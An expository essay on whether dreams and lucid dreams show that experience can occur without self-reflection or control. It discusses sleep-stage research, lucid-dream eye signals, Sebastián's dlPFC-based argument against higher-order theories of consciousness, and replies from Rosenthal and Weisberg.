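# Dreams as evidence that experience, self-reflection and control can come apart

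## Dreams, lucid dreams and the three things that may come apart

Dreaming is the experience people have during sleep. It is often vivid, and the sleeper usually takes it for real. For instance, a woman dreams that she is in her grandmother's kitchen when a tiger walks in from the garden. She sees its stripes, feels a jolt of fear and runs upstairs. Her grandmother died years ago and a stranger owns the house, but neither fact occurs to her until she wakes. During the dream she never thinks that she is dreaming, and she cannot control what the tiger does.

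In a lucid dream, the dreamer knows they are dreaming. They can realize this when the dream conflicts with their memories. *Findings From the International Lucid Dream Induction Study* gives the example of a dreamer who is talking to their grandfather in England, remembers that he is dead and that they have never been to England, and concludes that they are dreaming. Some lucid dreamers then control the dream, while others don't try, or try and fail.

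Both kinds of dream bear on the old question of whether a person can have experience without reflecting on it or being in control. Psychologists call it a dissociation when one capacity occurs without another, and a double dissociation when each occurs without the other. The tiger dream looks like a dissociation of experience from both self-reflection and control. If it is one, it counts against theories of consciousness that make experience depend on some awareness of one's own mental states. But "awareness", "reflection" and "control" each have several meanings, and the argument goes wrong if we confuse these meanings.

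### Experience, access and reflection

Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like for the subject to be in it. In the tiger dream, this includes the look of the stripes and the feel of the fear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dreams and Dreaming* (2015) applies the term to sensations, thoughts, impressions and emotions in dreams. Most philosophers today accept that dreams are experiences in this sense, though Norman Malcolm denied it in the 1950s.

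Cognitive access is the availability of a content for reporting, reasoning and guiding action. The woman has access to the tiger if she can choose the stairs because the tiger is blocking the garden door, or shout a warning to her sister in the dream. The content only has to be available at the time, so a dreamer may have had full access to something that she can't report after waking.

A higher-order thought (HOT) is a thought that one is in a certain mental state, such as "I am seeing red". According to the higher-order-thought theory, a mental state is conscious only when the person has such a thought about it. The thought itself is usually unconscious. In the tiger dream it would be something like "I am seeing a tiger", and the woman could have it without noticing it.

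Meta-awareness is explicit, reflective awareness of one's own current mental state. The dreamer would have it if she stopped on the stairs and thought, "I'm panicking, I can't think straight." She could think that and still believe the tiger was real, so a dreamer can have meta-awareness without being lucid. Lucidity is the special case of meta-awareness in which the dreamer recognises that she is dreaming.

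In the dream as first told, the woman sees the tiger and can act on seeing it, but she never reflects that she sees it or that she is dreaming. She has phenomenal consciousness and apparently has access, but she lacks meta-awareness. She may still have an unconscious higher-order thought, and inferring from her lack of reflection that she has none would assume the point in dispute. Her lack of reflection also doesn't show that she lacks access, since she can act on what she sees.

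Dream scientists' term "higher-order consciousness" is easy to confuse with philosophers' "higher-order thought". Dresler, Eibl and colleagues (2014), in *Volitional components of consciousness vary across wakefulness, dreaming and lucid dreaming*, follow a common division between basal consciousness, which comprises perceptions and emotions, and higher-order consciousness, which comprises reflection on them and access to one's past and plans. In their scheme, ordinary dreamers have only basal consciousness, while lucid dreamers have both. Higher-order consciousness in this sense is a set of waking abilities. A higher-order thought, as philosophers use the term, is much simpler, so a dreamer who lacks those abilities might still have one.

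### Three kinds of agency

Control also needs a careful definition. The plainest kind of agency in a dream is what the dream self does, where the dream self is the person the dreamer seems to be. The woman runs because she sees a tiger. Her real legs stay still because most of the body's muscles go slack in REM sleep, when such dreams are most common. People with REM sleep behaviour disorder lose this slackness, and some of them run or fight off a dreamed attacker in their sleep. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the dreams they report afterwards often match their movements. Ordinary dreams therefore contain goal-directed behaviour of a sort, so anyone who holds that ordinary dreamers lack agency must mean another kind of agency.

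Control may mean deliberately directing thought and attention. The woman would show it if she decided to work out where a tiger could have come from and kept her mind on the problem. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger thinks that people repeatedly lose this ability, both in dreams and when their minds wander by day, and that their thoughts are then unintentional mental behaviour instead of mental action. Frederik van Eeden, the Dutch psychiatrist who introduced the term "lucid dream" in 1913, listed directed attention among the powers that lucid dreamers regain, together with memory of waking life, "perfect awareness" and free will. Dresler and colleagues describe lucid dreams in much the same way, but the ten experienced lucid dreamers they questioned planned as little in lucid dreams as in ordinary ones, although they felt as free to act as when awake.

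Dream control is deliberate influence on the dream's scene, characters or plot, beyond the dreamed person's ordinary actions. The woman would have it if she turned the tiger into a cat by willing it. Horton (2020), in *Key Concepts in Dream Research*, warns that the public and some researchers confuse lucidity with control, and suggests defining control as voluntarily changing experience. That definition is a little too broad, because running upstairs also changes what the woman experiences, and she does it more or less voluntarily. The definition used here therefore excludes ordinary actions.

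Philosophers also disagree about whether dream imagery is something the dreamer does. Jonathan Ichikawa has argued that lucid control shows that dreams in general are subject to the will, even when nobody is deliberately controlling them. Cecily Whiteley replies that people with aphantasia cannot form mental images at will, yet many of them still dream in images, which suggests that dream imagery is passive. The two disagree about where the tiger comes from, but on either view the woman in the kitchen is not deliberately controlling the plot.

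Since lucidity and dream control are different things, there are four possible cases:

| | Without control | With control |
|---|---|---|
| **Not lucid** | She runs from the tiger and never doubts that it is real. | She wills the tiger into a cat and puts it down to a spell she learned at school. |
| **Lucid** | She knows that she is dreaming and orders the tiger to vanish, but it keeps coming. | She knows that she is dreaming and turns the tiger into a cat. |

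Real dreams do not always fit the table neatly. Konkoly, Appel and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time dialogue between experimenters and dreamers during REM sleep*, describe a 19-year-old who dreamed that he was inside his favourite video game. He thought, "okay this is probably a dream", and then, by his account, lost control of all his muscles while blood roared in his ears. He lost the most basic kind of agency, control of his dream body, when he already suspected that he was dreaming. But he signalled to the experimenters with his eyes during the same period of sleep, so the loss was either incomplete or brief.

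### Sleep stages and timed awakenings

Researchers divide sleep into stages by recording the brain's electrical activity through the scalp (the electroencephalogram, or EEG), eye movements and muscle tone. REM sleep is named for its rapid eye movements. During REM sleep, the EEG is low in amplitude and resembles that of an awake person, while most muscles are nearly paralysed. All other sleep is non-REM. *A dream EEG and mentation database* (Wong, Herzog and colleagues, 2025) summarises the current scoring rules, which split non-REM sleep into three stages. In N1, at sleep onset, the brain's rhythms slow and the eyes roll. N2, or light sleep, has brief bursts at 12 to 16 cycles per second (sleep spindles) and large single waves (K-complexes). N3, or deep sleep, has trains of high, slow waves.

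Experimenters collect dream reports by waking people at chosen moments and asking what they were experiencing just before. Some people recall specific content. Some are convinced that they were experiencing something but cannot recall any of it, which researchers call a white dream. Others recall nothing and have no impression of having experienced anything. That last answer is ambiguous, because people would give it whether they had no experience or had completely forgotten one.

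Wong and colleagues pooled 20 datasets from such studies, with 505 participants and 2,643 awakenings. In the 1,550 awakenings they tabulated by sleep stage, people recalled some experience after 81% of awakenings from REM sleep, 88% from N1, 56% from N2 and 48% from N3, though the N3 figure comes from only 64 awakenings. In 2000, an influential review by Tore Nielsen had put the rates at about 82% for REM sleep and 43% for non-REM.

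All these rates depend on what counts as a dream. The database includes any experience that the sleeper recalls, even a single thought or image. Fox and Girn (2016), in *Neural correlates of self-generated imagery and cognition throughout the sleep cycle*, draw on earlier reviews to separate mental activity of any kind from immersive, hallucinatory dreaming. In REM sleep both rates are about 80%. In N2 about half of awakenings yield mental activity, but only 15 to 25% yield an immersive dream. In deep sleep the rates are 40 to 50% and about 10%. For sleep onset, Fox and Girn put mental activity of any kind at about 40%, less than half the rate in the database. Definitions cannot explain that gap, since both figures count any mental activity. Sleep onset changes quickly, so the rate may depend on exactly when the experimenter wakes the sleeper.

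A dream like the one about the tiger is therefore most likely to come from REM sleep, and the dispute over which brain areas dreamers use is largely about that stage. But REM sleep and dreaming are not the same thing. In the pooled data, 17% of awakenings from REM sleep produced no sign of any experience.

Lucid dreams are far rarer than dreams in general. A meta-analysis by Saunders and colleagues, cited in *Lucid dreaming increased during the COVID-19 pandemic*, estimates that 55% of people have had at least one lucid dream and that 23% have one at least monthly. In BrainFacts' *The Fascinating Neuroscience of Lucid Dreaming*, the researcher Benjamin Baird estimates that about one person in a thousand has them spontaneously and regularly. The two estimates are compatible only if "regularly" means much more often than once a month. Laboratories cannot produce lucid dreams on demand. Konkoly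 and colleagues studied experienced lucid dreamers, a patient with narcolepsy who had frequent lucid dreams, and newcomers they trained, and participants signalled a lucid dream in only 15 of 57 sessions with REM sleep.

### The eye signal

The near-paralysis of REM sleep spares the eye muscles, so lucid dreamers can communicate without waking up. Keith Hearne, in his 1978 doctoral thesis, and Stephen LaBerge and colleagues, in 1981, asked people to make an agreed pattern of eye movements as soon as they became lucid. LaBerge, Baird and Zimbardo (2018), in *Smooth tracking of visual targets distinguishes lucid REM sleep dreaming*, used a common form of the instruction, which is to look rapidly all the way to the left and then all the way to the right, twice in a row. Electrodes near the eyes pick up these wide sweeps, which stand out from the smaller movements of ordinary REM sleep. The EEG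 and the muscle recording show which stage of sleep the person is in, and after waking the person can confirm that they were lucid and signalled. The signal shows when the person realised they were dreaming, and it is evidence against the suspicion that people invent their lucidity as they wake up.

Mota-Rolim (2020) raises two concerns about the method in *On Moving the Eyes to Flag Lucid Dreaming*. The first is that involuntary eye movements in REM sleep often come in bursts of two to five, which can resemble a signal of four, so he recommends at least six. (Some participants in the study by Konkoly and colleagues used exactly six.) The second is that signalling may bring the sleeper closer to waking. In preliminary recordings, he saw bursts of alpha rhythm, typical of relaxed wakefulness, during some of the signals, and people new to lucid dreaming often report that they wake as soon as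 they try to signal. Experienced lucid dreamers have longer and steadier lucid dreams, perhaps within stable REM sleep. Most laboratories test these experienced dreamers, who are a small minority. The signallers are still asleep by the usual standards, since lucid REM sleep meets the formal scoring criteria for REM sleep, but these concerns are a reason for caution in generalising from the signallers to everyone else.

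A more basic limit is that the method works only for lucid dreams, as Rosen (2013) points out in *What I make up when I wake up*. A dreamer who does not know that she is dreaming cannot follow an instruction to signal that she knows. A missing signal also does not prove that a dream was not lucid. One Dutch participant in Konkoly and colleagues' study gave no lucidity signal, but she answered two sums correctly with eye movements and reported on waking that she had been aware that she was dreaming. So responses made during sleep provide direct evidence that some dreamers reflect, while the claim that ordinary dreamers do not reflect rests mainly on what they say after waking.

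Philosophers and dream researchers take four main positions on what dreams show. Miguel Ángel Sebastián argues that ordinary dreams involve experience without reflection or cognitive access, because the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (dlPFC), a frontal brain area tied to working memory and deliberate control, is largely inactive in REM sleep. Defenders of the theories he criticises reply that dreams are not evidence against them, since a dreamer who never reflects may still have unconscious higher-order thoughts or some modest form of access. Tracey Kahan and Stephen LaBerge dispute the premise that reflection is absent from ordinary dreams, and hold that dreamers reflect less than people who are awake but differ from them only in degree. Sceptics about dream reports, including Rosen, doubt that what people say after waking is good enough evidence of what they did or did not think while asleep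 to support the argument.

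## The case that dreams are experience without reflection

Dream researchers described dreams as experience without reflection well before Sebastián used the idea against particular theories of consciousness. They argued from what dreams are like, whereas he argued from which parts of the brain are active during them. The researchers' case is easier to accept, but a higher-order theorist could accept nearly all of it.

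### What dreams keep and what they lose

Antti Revonsuo, a Finnish cognitive neuroscientist, makes the boldest claim in his book *Inner Presence*, that the dreaming brain shows phenomenal consciousness in a "very special, pure, and isolated form". In a review of the book, Leary lists three theses behind this claim: the dreaming brain produces phenomenal consciousness, dreams include the full range of phenomenal contents, and dream experience has much the same overall form as waking experience. In *Dreaming as a model system for consciousness research* (2010), Revonsuo and Katja Valli propose using the dreaming brain to study consciousness, as geneticists use the fruit fly.

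"Pure" could mean two things here. One is that dreams are cut off from the senses and the muscles. The woman who dreams of the tiger is lying still in a dark room, but in her dream she is in a bright kitchen and runs upstairs. Mudrik and Lamy (2007), in another review of *Inner Presence*, explain that Revonsuo infers from such cases that consciousness depends on neither sensory input nor bodily movement. That is a serious problem for theories on which experience consists of interaction with the environment. But it doesn't show whether dreams lack reflection, because a brain cut off from the world could still reflect a great deal, as happens in lucid dreams.

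The claim that dreams are experience without reflection can also mean that dreams contain nothing but experience. According to Leary, Revonsuo justifies his choice of dreaming as a model by saying that phenomenal consciousness is all there is in dreams. This would separate experience from reflection, but it is too strong, since people in ordinary dreams also talk, make plans and draw conclusions, often bad ones. Leary objects that the dreaming brain borrows its contents from waking life, because someone who had only ever seen in black, white and grey could not dream in colour. That may be true, but where a dream's contents come from doesn't settle whether the dreamer can experience them without reflecting.

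Allan Hobson, a psychiatrist at Harvard, gives a more careful account of what dreams keep and lose, using the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman's distinction between primary and secondary consciousness. Dresler and colleagues call these basal and higher-order consciousness. In *The Neurobiology of Consciousness*, Hobson (2009) writes that secondary consciousness includes insight, abstraction and awareness of awareness, which dreams normally lack. A table of findings he compiled the same year shows that people think most when awake and least in REM sleep, while hallucination follows the opposite pattern. Dreamers also misidentify other characters without noticing, and only 20% of dream incidents have an identifiable source in memory.

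Hobson thinks dreams include a strong sense of oneself as an agent moving through space. *Waking and dreaming consciousness*, which he wrote with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, lists first-person agency among the things that dreaming heightens, and describes critical judgement, self-reflection, orientation and memory as "in abeyance". So on his account, ordinary dreams separate experience from reflection much more clearly than they separate it from agency. The woman running from the tiger may feel more like an agent than she does at her desk, but she loses the ability to step back and decide what to do about her situation as a whole.

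Calling dreams "primary consciousness" can make this case look stronger than it is. In *Insight and Dissociation in Lucid Dreaming and Psychosis*, Ursula Voss and colleagues take primary consciousness to be whatever is present "before reflection, judgment or reasoning have set in". On this definition, the label presupposes that dreamers don't reflect. The evidence has to come from findings like those in Hobson's table, which are less absolute. They include some rational thinking, and dreamers who recognise what other characters have in mind.

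The philosophers Jennifer Windt and Thomas Metzinger described the same losses in 2007 as deficits of the dream self. In a non-lucid dream, it lacks metacognitive insight (it doesn't grasp what kind of state it is in), stable agency and reliable autobiographical memory. These deficits plausibly reinforce one another. The woman does not remember that her grandmother is dead, so nothing prompts her to wonder about the kitchen, and if she did wonder, she might not be able to stay focused on the question. The key idea, as Windt explains in *Dream deception, cognitive corruption, and insight in dreams* on The Brains Blog, is that the dream self becomes a cognitive agent only with lucidity.

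Windt now thinks this is only partly right, and that dream thinking is often corrupted rather than absent. Her best examples are prelucid dreams, in which people wonder whether they are dreaming and get it wrong. A dreamer may conclude that she is awake while giving a speech in her underpants, or reason that she can't be dreaming because she can fly. Even people who know they are dreaming may write the dream down within it, expecting to have the notes in the morning. Someone who asks whether she is dreaming is reflecting, however badly, so the case for experience without reflection has to rest on dreams in which the question never comes up, like the one about the tiger.

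Lucid dreams also support this position. Jean-Paul Sartre thought that realising one was dreaming would end the dream, but Windt points out that this insight can coexist with vivid and bizarre imagery. Hobson suggests that lucid dreamers may have dreaming and waking consciousness at once, with the waking part observing the dream. Suppose the woman has the tiger dream twice, with the same stripes and the same jolt of fear, but only the second time does she think "this is a dream". If she can begin to reflect without the scene changing, it is natural to conclude that the scene did not depend on reflection. Real dreams never match so neatly, and lucidity may well change how frightening a tiger is, but the comparison shows why many researchers find the position obvious.

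However, all of this concerns meta-awareness, and we can't tell from what dreamers fail to reflect on whether they have unconscious higher-order thoughts.

### Sebastián's argument

Sebastián tries to settle the matter by way of the brain. In outline, he asks which brain area supplies the access that these theories require, and then whether that area is working when people dream. Sebastián, in *Not a HOT Dream*, sets the argument out as a reductio, which means that he assumes the view he opposes and derives a contradiction from it:

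1. Phenomenal consciousness depends on the cognitive access that underlies report.
2. In the case of visual experience, that access depends on the left dlPFC.
3. So visual experience depends on the left dlPFC (from 1 and 2).
4. People have visual experiences in REM sleep.
5. The dlPFC is deactivated in REM sleep.
6. So visual experience does not depend on the dlPFC (from 4 and 5).
7. Since 3 and 6 contradict each other, 1 is false.

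"Depends" here applies only to creatures like us under the actual laws of nature, so imaginary beings with other kinds of brain are irrelevant. The access in step 1 is only the part of cognitive access that underlies report. A creature can have this capacity without reporting anything, so a sleeper who can't move their mouth could have it, and so could an animal without language.

Sebastián infers nothing from the woman's failure to realise that she is dreaming. His argument would work even if dreamers were excellent at noticing oddities, as long as the brain area that supplies access was not working. But this makes the whole argument depend on claims about one area of cortex. A reductio shows only that its premises can't all be true, so anyone who wants to keep step 1 can reject step 2, 4 or 5 instead, or deny that step 6 follows.

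Sebastián argues mainly against David Rosenthal, the best-known defender of the higher-order-thought theory. Rosenthal holds that a creature that can communicate can report a mental state if and only if that state is conscious. Combined with the theory, this claim commits him to something like step 1.

The second target is Michael Tye's PANIC theory, which involves no higher-order thoughts. PANIC stands for Poised, Abstract, Non-conceptual, Intentional Content. On this theory, an experience of the tiger represents the world as being a certain way (intentional content). That content does not depend on which particular tiger is there (abstract), the woman needs no concepts to have it (non-conceptual), and it is available to the systems that form beliefs and guide behaviour (poised). Being poised is a form of access. To apply step 1 to Tye's theory, Sebastián assumes that the access that serves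 belief and behaviour is the same as the access that serves report. He calls this plausible, but dreams give some reason to doubt it, because the woman picks the stairs based on where she sees the tiger.

### The experiment behind step 2

Step 2 rests on a single brain-imaging experiment by Lau and Passingham (2006), in *Relative blindsight in normal observers and the neural correlate of visual consciousness*. They wanted to avoid a problem with most studies of this kind. When people say they saw a shape, they are usually also better at identifying it, so a scan that compares "seen" with "not seen" may pick out areas that process the shape well, even if those areas have nothing to do with awareness.

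People with blindsight show that it is possible to identify things accurately without reporting seeing them. They have damage to the primary visual cortex and deny seeing things in part of their visual field, yet some identify what is there more than 80% of the time when made to choose. Lau and Passingham looked for a milder version in healthy people, which they called relative blindsight, where people are equally accurate in two conditions but differ in how often they say they saw anything.

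Volunteers looked at a black screen on which a white square or diamond, the target, appeared very briefly. A second figure, the mask, then appeared in the same place, with inner edges that fitted closely around the target. The volunteers reported whether the target was a square or a diamond, and whether they had seen it or were guessing.

A mask of this kind makes the first figure, the target, harder to see. People identify the target easily when the delay between it and the mask is very short or very long, but do worse in between. A graph of accuracy against delay is therefore U-shaped, and the same accuracy occurs at two delays, one on each side of the dip. Lau and Passingham found such a pair at 33 and 100 milliseconds. Volunteers told squares from diamonds about equally well at both delays, but more often said that they had guessed at 33 milliseconds. Morales, Chiang and Lau (2015), in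 *Controlling for performance capacity confounds in neuroimaging studies of conscious awareness*, put this difference at only about 10% of trials.

Lau and Passingham scanned the volunteers with functional MRI during the task. The middle part of the left dlPFC, known as area 46, was more active at the longer delay, where people more often reported seeing the target. According to the extracts in MindBlog's *Brain correlates of visual consciousness* (2006), no other area differed. Activity in the parietal cortex, which earlier studies had linked to awareness at least as strongly, did not differ even when the researchers relaxed their statistical threshold. Comparing correct with incorrect answers, by contrast, showed widespread activity in the prefrontal, premotor, parietal and temporal cortex. So it seems that a broad network helps people get the shape right, and one small frontal area is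 related to whether they say they saw it.

Lau and Passingham concluded that the prefrontal cortex matters for the subjective side of perception. Sebastián needs only the weaker claim that this area underlies the judgement "I saw it", which both his opponents and his allies can grant. Ned Block, the philosopher whose distinction between phenomenal and access consciousness Sebastián uses, has suggested that the level of experience itself might be higher than the "seen" answers imply but lower than accuracy implies. On that view, the scan showed activity underlying the judgement but not the experience. Rosenthal wrote in 2008 that it was "reasonable to explore identifying" the activity in area 46 with higher-order thoughts. Sebastián treats this as explicit acceptance, but it reads more like interest in a hypothesis that Rosenthal could drop without giving up his theory.

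The evidence for step 2 is weaker than Sebastián suggests. Step 2 is the claim that access *depends* on the dlPFC, but a scan shows only that activity there rises when "seen" answers become more common. The MindBlog extracts propose testing this further by giving the same task to patients with damage to the area.

Researchers also dispute what the "seen" answers measured. Jannati and Di Lollo (2012), in *Relative blindsight arises from a criterion confound in metacontrast masking*, repeated the task with 30 students and again found equal accuracy at delays of 35 and 105 milliseconds, but fewer "seen" answers at the shorter one. They argued that people were using different cues at the two delays. At short delays the visual system fuses target and mask into one image, in which the target's shape is visible only from four small black triangles left at its edges. People can work out the right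 answer from the triangles but may be reluctant to say that they *saw* a square. At the longer delay they see the shape itself.

To test this, Jannati and Di Lollo used a task with one cue throughout. Twenty-two people said whether a dot was missing from the left or the right column of a small pattern. Accuracy matched at delays of 28 and 250 milliseconds, and also at 56 and 112, and the rate of "seen" answers did not differ within either pair. In a third experiment, people said "seen" much more often when the instructions asked whether they *think* they saw the target than when the instructions asked whether they *actually* saw it, but they were no more accurate. Jannati and Di Lollo admit that their account of how the triangles lower confidence is speculative, but the dot experiment is a real problem for the claim that the original task isolated awareness.

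Later results are mixed. Balsdon and Azzopardi, in *Absolute and relative blindsight*, repeated the original experiment and found that the effect disappeared when they measured accuracy with a task that removes people's bias towards one answer. Maniscalco and Lau (2016), in *The signal processing architecture underlying subjective reports of sensory awareness*, did replicate the gap between accuracy and reported visibility. Step 2 also has some support from recordings made with electrodes inside the skull. *The involvement of the human prefrontal cortex* reports activity related to visual awareness 200 to 300 milliseconds after a stimulus, mostly in the middle lateral prefrontal cortex, even after the researchers had minimised the effects of preparing a movement to respond. There are therefore decent grounds for thinking that this region takes part in judging that one has seen something,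 but much less reason to think that the judgement is impossible without it.

### From REM sleep to the conclusion

Step 4, that people have visual experiences in REM sleep, is the one most people would accept immediately. Sebastián supports it with the high rate of dream reports after REM sleep, and he answers sceptics with evidence from lucid dreams. Besides the eye signals, he cites a 1982 experiment in which Stephen LaBerge and William Dement asked lucid dreamers to hold their breath or breathe rapidly in the dream, and to mark the interval with eye movements. The dreamers reported doing so nine times, and each time a judge who had only the recordings correctly identified which they had done.

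This fits awkwardly with step 5. Brain scans show reduced activity in the left dlPFC during REM sleep, including in sleepers who reported dreams when woken. But Sebastián also expects the area to become active again in lucid dreams, and cites early evidence that it does. If so, step 5 is false for the dreams that best prove step 4, and the argument has to rely on ordinary dreams, where the proof of experience is less direct. Sebastián replies that it would be very odd if lucid dreams were experiences and ordinary dreams were not. That seems right, especially since a dream can become lucid halfway through, and few people would say that the dreamer began to experience it only then.

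The step from 4 and 5 to 6 is more doubtful, because "deactivated" means less active than in waking, not switched off. Lau has a theory that relies on this difference. He thinks that the dlPFC distinguishes real signals in the visual areas from noise. In REM sleep the noise rises, the underactive dlPFC sets the threshold for a signal too low, and the person sees things that are not there. On this theory the woman sees a tiger *because* her dlPFC misclassifies noise as a signal, so her experience still depends on it. Sebastián concedes that if Lau is right the argument is invalid. But he asks how low dlPFC activity can lead to more seeing in a dream when, in the masking experiment, more seeing went with higher activity.

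The concession exempts other theories besides Lau's. Tye could say that the dlPFC is a filter that determines which contents become poised, and that it lets too much through during sleep. A higher-order theorist could say that the thought in the dlPFC is merely "I see *this*", which refers to a visual state elsewhere and adds no detail of its own. Such a thought might need little activity even when the dream is rich.

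Sebastián denies Rosenthal the same escape. In Rosenthal's theory the higher-order thought must spell out its content, as in "I see a square", so a richer experience needs more such thoughts or more detailed ones. Dreams are often rich, so one would expect the area that produces these thoughts to be busy in REM sleep. This is the point on which the whole case against Rosenthal turns, and it takes for granted that more thought content shows up as more activity on a scan. That is a reasonable guess about the brain, but Sebastián gives no independent evidence for it. (Rosenthal could also say that another brain area takes over in sleep, which Sebastián thinks would be a pointless duplication.)

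Peter Carruthers's theory is exempt for a different reason. He holds that a perceptual state is phenomenally conscious when it is available to the mindreading system, which people use to attribute mental states to themselves and others, whether or not it causes an actual higher-order thought. Sebastián thinks it plausible that mindreading doesn't depend on the access that underlies report, and in that case Carruthers never accepted step 1. Hobson's table fits this well, since dreamers who can tell what other characters are thinking presumably have a working mindreading system.

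### How the argument relates to Block's overflow claim

Block had already argued that experience can outrun, or "overflow", access. His best-known evidence comes from partial-report experiments, which George Sperling introduced in 1960. An experimenter flashes up a grid of letters, for instance three rows of four, too briefly for people to move their eyes across it. People say that they saw all the letters but can name only about four. If a tone played just after the grid disappears indicates which row to report, they can name most of the letters in that row, whichever it is. So they must have briefly kept detailed information about the whole grid. Block concludes that they experienced more letters than their working memory could hold, and so more than they could access.

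Mudrik and Lamy point out that the same results would also occur if the letters were unconscious until the cue arrived and attention to a row then made them conscious. They doubt that any behavioural test could decide between the two explanations. People cannot report what they are not attending to, and a test that bypasses report does not show consciousness, because people can respond accurately to things they are not aware of. Revonsuo replies with evidence from brain damage. People with simultanagnosia see only the one object they are attending to, and their experience seems very different from normal vision. That difference would be strange if people with normal vision were also blind to whatever they weren't attending to. Mudrik and Lamy find this argument insightful, but the partial-report results still fit both explanations.

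Sebastián, in *Dreams* (2014), presents his argument as a way around this deadlock. He agrees with Block that access is not part of what makes a state an experience. Block compares how much people experience with how much they can access, whereas Sebastián looks for a time when people have experiences while the mechanism of access is not working. If there is such a time, the argument does not depend on the capacity of working memory. His claim is also stronger than overflow. In Sperling's task, people can report any row once the tone sounds, so a defender of access can say that all the letters were accessible, even if nobody could access them all at once. If Sebastián is right about the dlPFC, the woman's tiger is not accessible even in this sense while she dreams.

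Sebastián also claims that dreams give him a methodological advantage over Block. Critics often object to Block that science couldn't study experience without access, because nobody could ever report it. Dreamers do report their dreams, but only later, when the dlPFC is working again. This delay raises a problem that Block doesn't face in the same form. To describe the tiger at breakfast, the woman must have stored something about it while she slept, and someone who thinks experience requires access may say that anything stored in a usable form was accessible to her at the time. Sebastián has to hold that the brain can store an experience for later report even while the access that underlies report is missing.

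## How higher-order and access theories answer

The simplest argument against higher-order theories is that dreamers have experiences without reflecting. This is easy to answer on David Rosenthal's theory, because the thought it requires isn't reflective. Someone dreaming of a tiger needs only a thought such as "I am seeing a tiger", without checking whether it is true or realising that they are asleep. Sebastián's argument is harder to answer because it is about the brain, though critics have questioned several of its steps.

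### The thoughts one dream requires

As the tiger walks in, the woman's brain produces a visual state that represents a striped animal by the garden door. Rosenthal thinks that such a state can occur unconsciously, as in masking experiments, where people respond to figures they deny having seen. The state is conscious if she also has the thought "I am seeing a striped animal". Likewise, her fear is conscious if she has the thought that she is afraid, and her decision that the stairs are the only way out is conscious if she has a thought about it. She never thinks "this is a dream", but none of the other thoughts depends on that one.

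| Thought | What it is about | Must she have it to see the tiger consciously? |
|---|---|---|
| "There is a tiger by the door." | The tiger | No. It is about the world, not about her own mind. |
| "I am seeing a tiger." | Her visual state | Yes, but the thought can be unconscious. |
| "I notice myself thinking that I see a tiger." | Her higher-order thought | No. This is introspection. |
| "I am dreaming." | Where the scene comes from | No. This is lucidity. |

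Rosenthal thinks higher-order thoughts are usually unconscious because people rarely have a further thought about them. According to *Consciousness, Consciousness, & More Consciousness!*, a blog post about one of his talks, he uses this to explain why we don't find such thoughts in our experience.

"I am seeing a tiger" is strictly false, since her eyes are closed and there is no tiger. This doesn't matter, because she only has to be aware of herself as being in a visual state, and she can be wrong about where that state came from. Her mistake doesn't prove that she has the thought, though. Her account of the dream is compatible with her taking herself to be seeing a real tiger, but also with her simply taking the tiger to be real, which is a thought about the tiger rather than about herself.

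There is some reason to think a dreamer could have such thoughts. Rosenthal (2025), in *Dennett, nonhuman animals, and consciousness*, argues that they are less demanding than metacognition, in which a creature monitors and assesses its own thinking, and that some monkeys and great apes are capable even of that. He traces them to infants' need to learn very early that the sight of their mother's face goes with the sound of her voice. No single sense can represent that link, so he concludes that infants represent it in thought, as a link between their own sensations. If he is right, a dreamer who hears a growl and expects to see a tiger may be relying on an ability older and simpler than the judgement she has lost. Conscious *thoughts*, such as the decision about the stairs, require more on his account, because he thinks people become aware of their thoughts by learning to describe them in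 language. But people talk in their dreams, so they presumably keep that ability as well.

Rosenthal also distinguishes a conscious creature, which is awake and responsive to its surroundings, from a conscious mental state, which is one the creature is aware of being in. A sleeper isn't conscious in the first sense, but some of her mental states may still be conscious, so Rosenthal can accept that dreams are experiences.

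This defence works only for theories in which higher-order awareness can be unreflective. The tiger dream would be a straightforward counterexample to a theory that experience requires meta-awareness, so that the woman would have to stop and think about what she was seeing. The defence also makes dream reports nearly useless for testing Rosenthal's theory, because a dreamer who had unconscious higher-order thoughts would give the same report as one who had none, and so Sebastián turned to evidence from the brain.

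### Weisberg on unclear data and sparse dreams

Sebastián presented his argument at an online conference in 2011, and Richard Brown published it with two replies in the collection *Consciousness Inside and Out*. In one reply, *Sweet dreams are made of this?*, Weisberg (2014) first argues that the data from dream studies are hard enough to interpret that a higher-order theorist can contest Sebastián's claims. The theorist could even accept that lucid dreamers have experiences, since they can signal from inside the dream, but deny that ordinary dreamers do.

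Sebastián, in *I Cannot Tell You (Everything) About My Dreams*, calls this a desperate move and cites evidence that ordinary dreamers have imagery while asleep. In a 1957 experiment by William Dement and Nathaniel Kleitman, one sleeper's eyes moved up and down during REM sleep, and on waking he reported a dream of climbing ladders and looking up and down as he climbed. In 2010, Laurène Leclair-Visonneau and colleagues studied people with REM sleep behaviour disorder, who act out their dreams. When rapid eye movements accompanied an action such as grabbing an invisible object or climbing an invisible ladder, the eyes moved in the direction of the action in the great majority of cases.

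These findings make it unlikely that people invent the whole dream as they wake up. But they wouldn't show someone who accepts Rosenthal's view of perception that the imagery was conscious. One of his examples is Helen, a macaque whose primary visual cortex researchers removed in the 1960s. She learned to walk around obstacles and catch flies in midair, and Rosenthal argues from human blindsight that she did all of this without conscious vision. If unconscious vision can guide actions like these, unconscious imagery could presumably guide a sleeper's eyes up a ladder in a dream.

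So a higher-order theorist can consistently say that ordinary dreams are unconscious. In one version, the dreamer forms a higher-order thought about the stored dream only on waking, and the dream becomes conscious then. Sebastián notes that Rosenthal suggested something like this in conversation. But the view is hard to accept, because it implies that the woman felt no fear when the tiger came in and that the fear she remembers began only after she woke. And if the only reason to call dreams unconscious is that the theory implies it, dreams can no longer count as evidence for or against the theory.

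Weisberg's more promising reply accepts that ordinary dreams are experiences. He points out that the dlPFC is less active in REM sleep but not inactive, and suggests that the remaining activity could support a few higher-order thoughts. A few would be enough if dreams contain much less than they seem to. A higher-order theorist should then expect roughly the low dlPFC activity found in REM sleep. Brown reasons in the introduction to *Consciousness Inside and Out* that if dreams are less vivid than waking experience, the areas responsible for experience should be less active too.

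In a sparse version of the tiger dream, the woman sees a large striped animal and knows that she is in her grandmother's kitchen, but she sees no particular number of stripes or pattern on the tiles. She might fill in the tile pattern at breakfast, when someone asks what the kitchen looked like. Weisberg appeals to his own dreams, which he finds not especially vivid. Better support comes from a 1992 study by Rechtschaffen and Buchignani, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites as evidence that dream images may lack colour saturation and background detail. Some philosophers also think that dreamers experience only what they are attending to, with no background.

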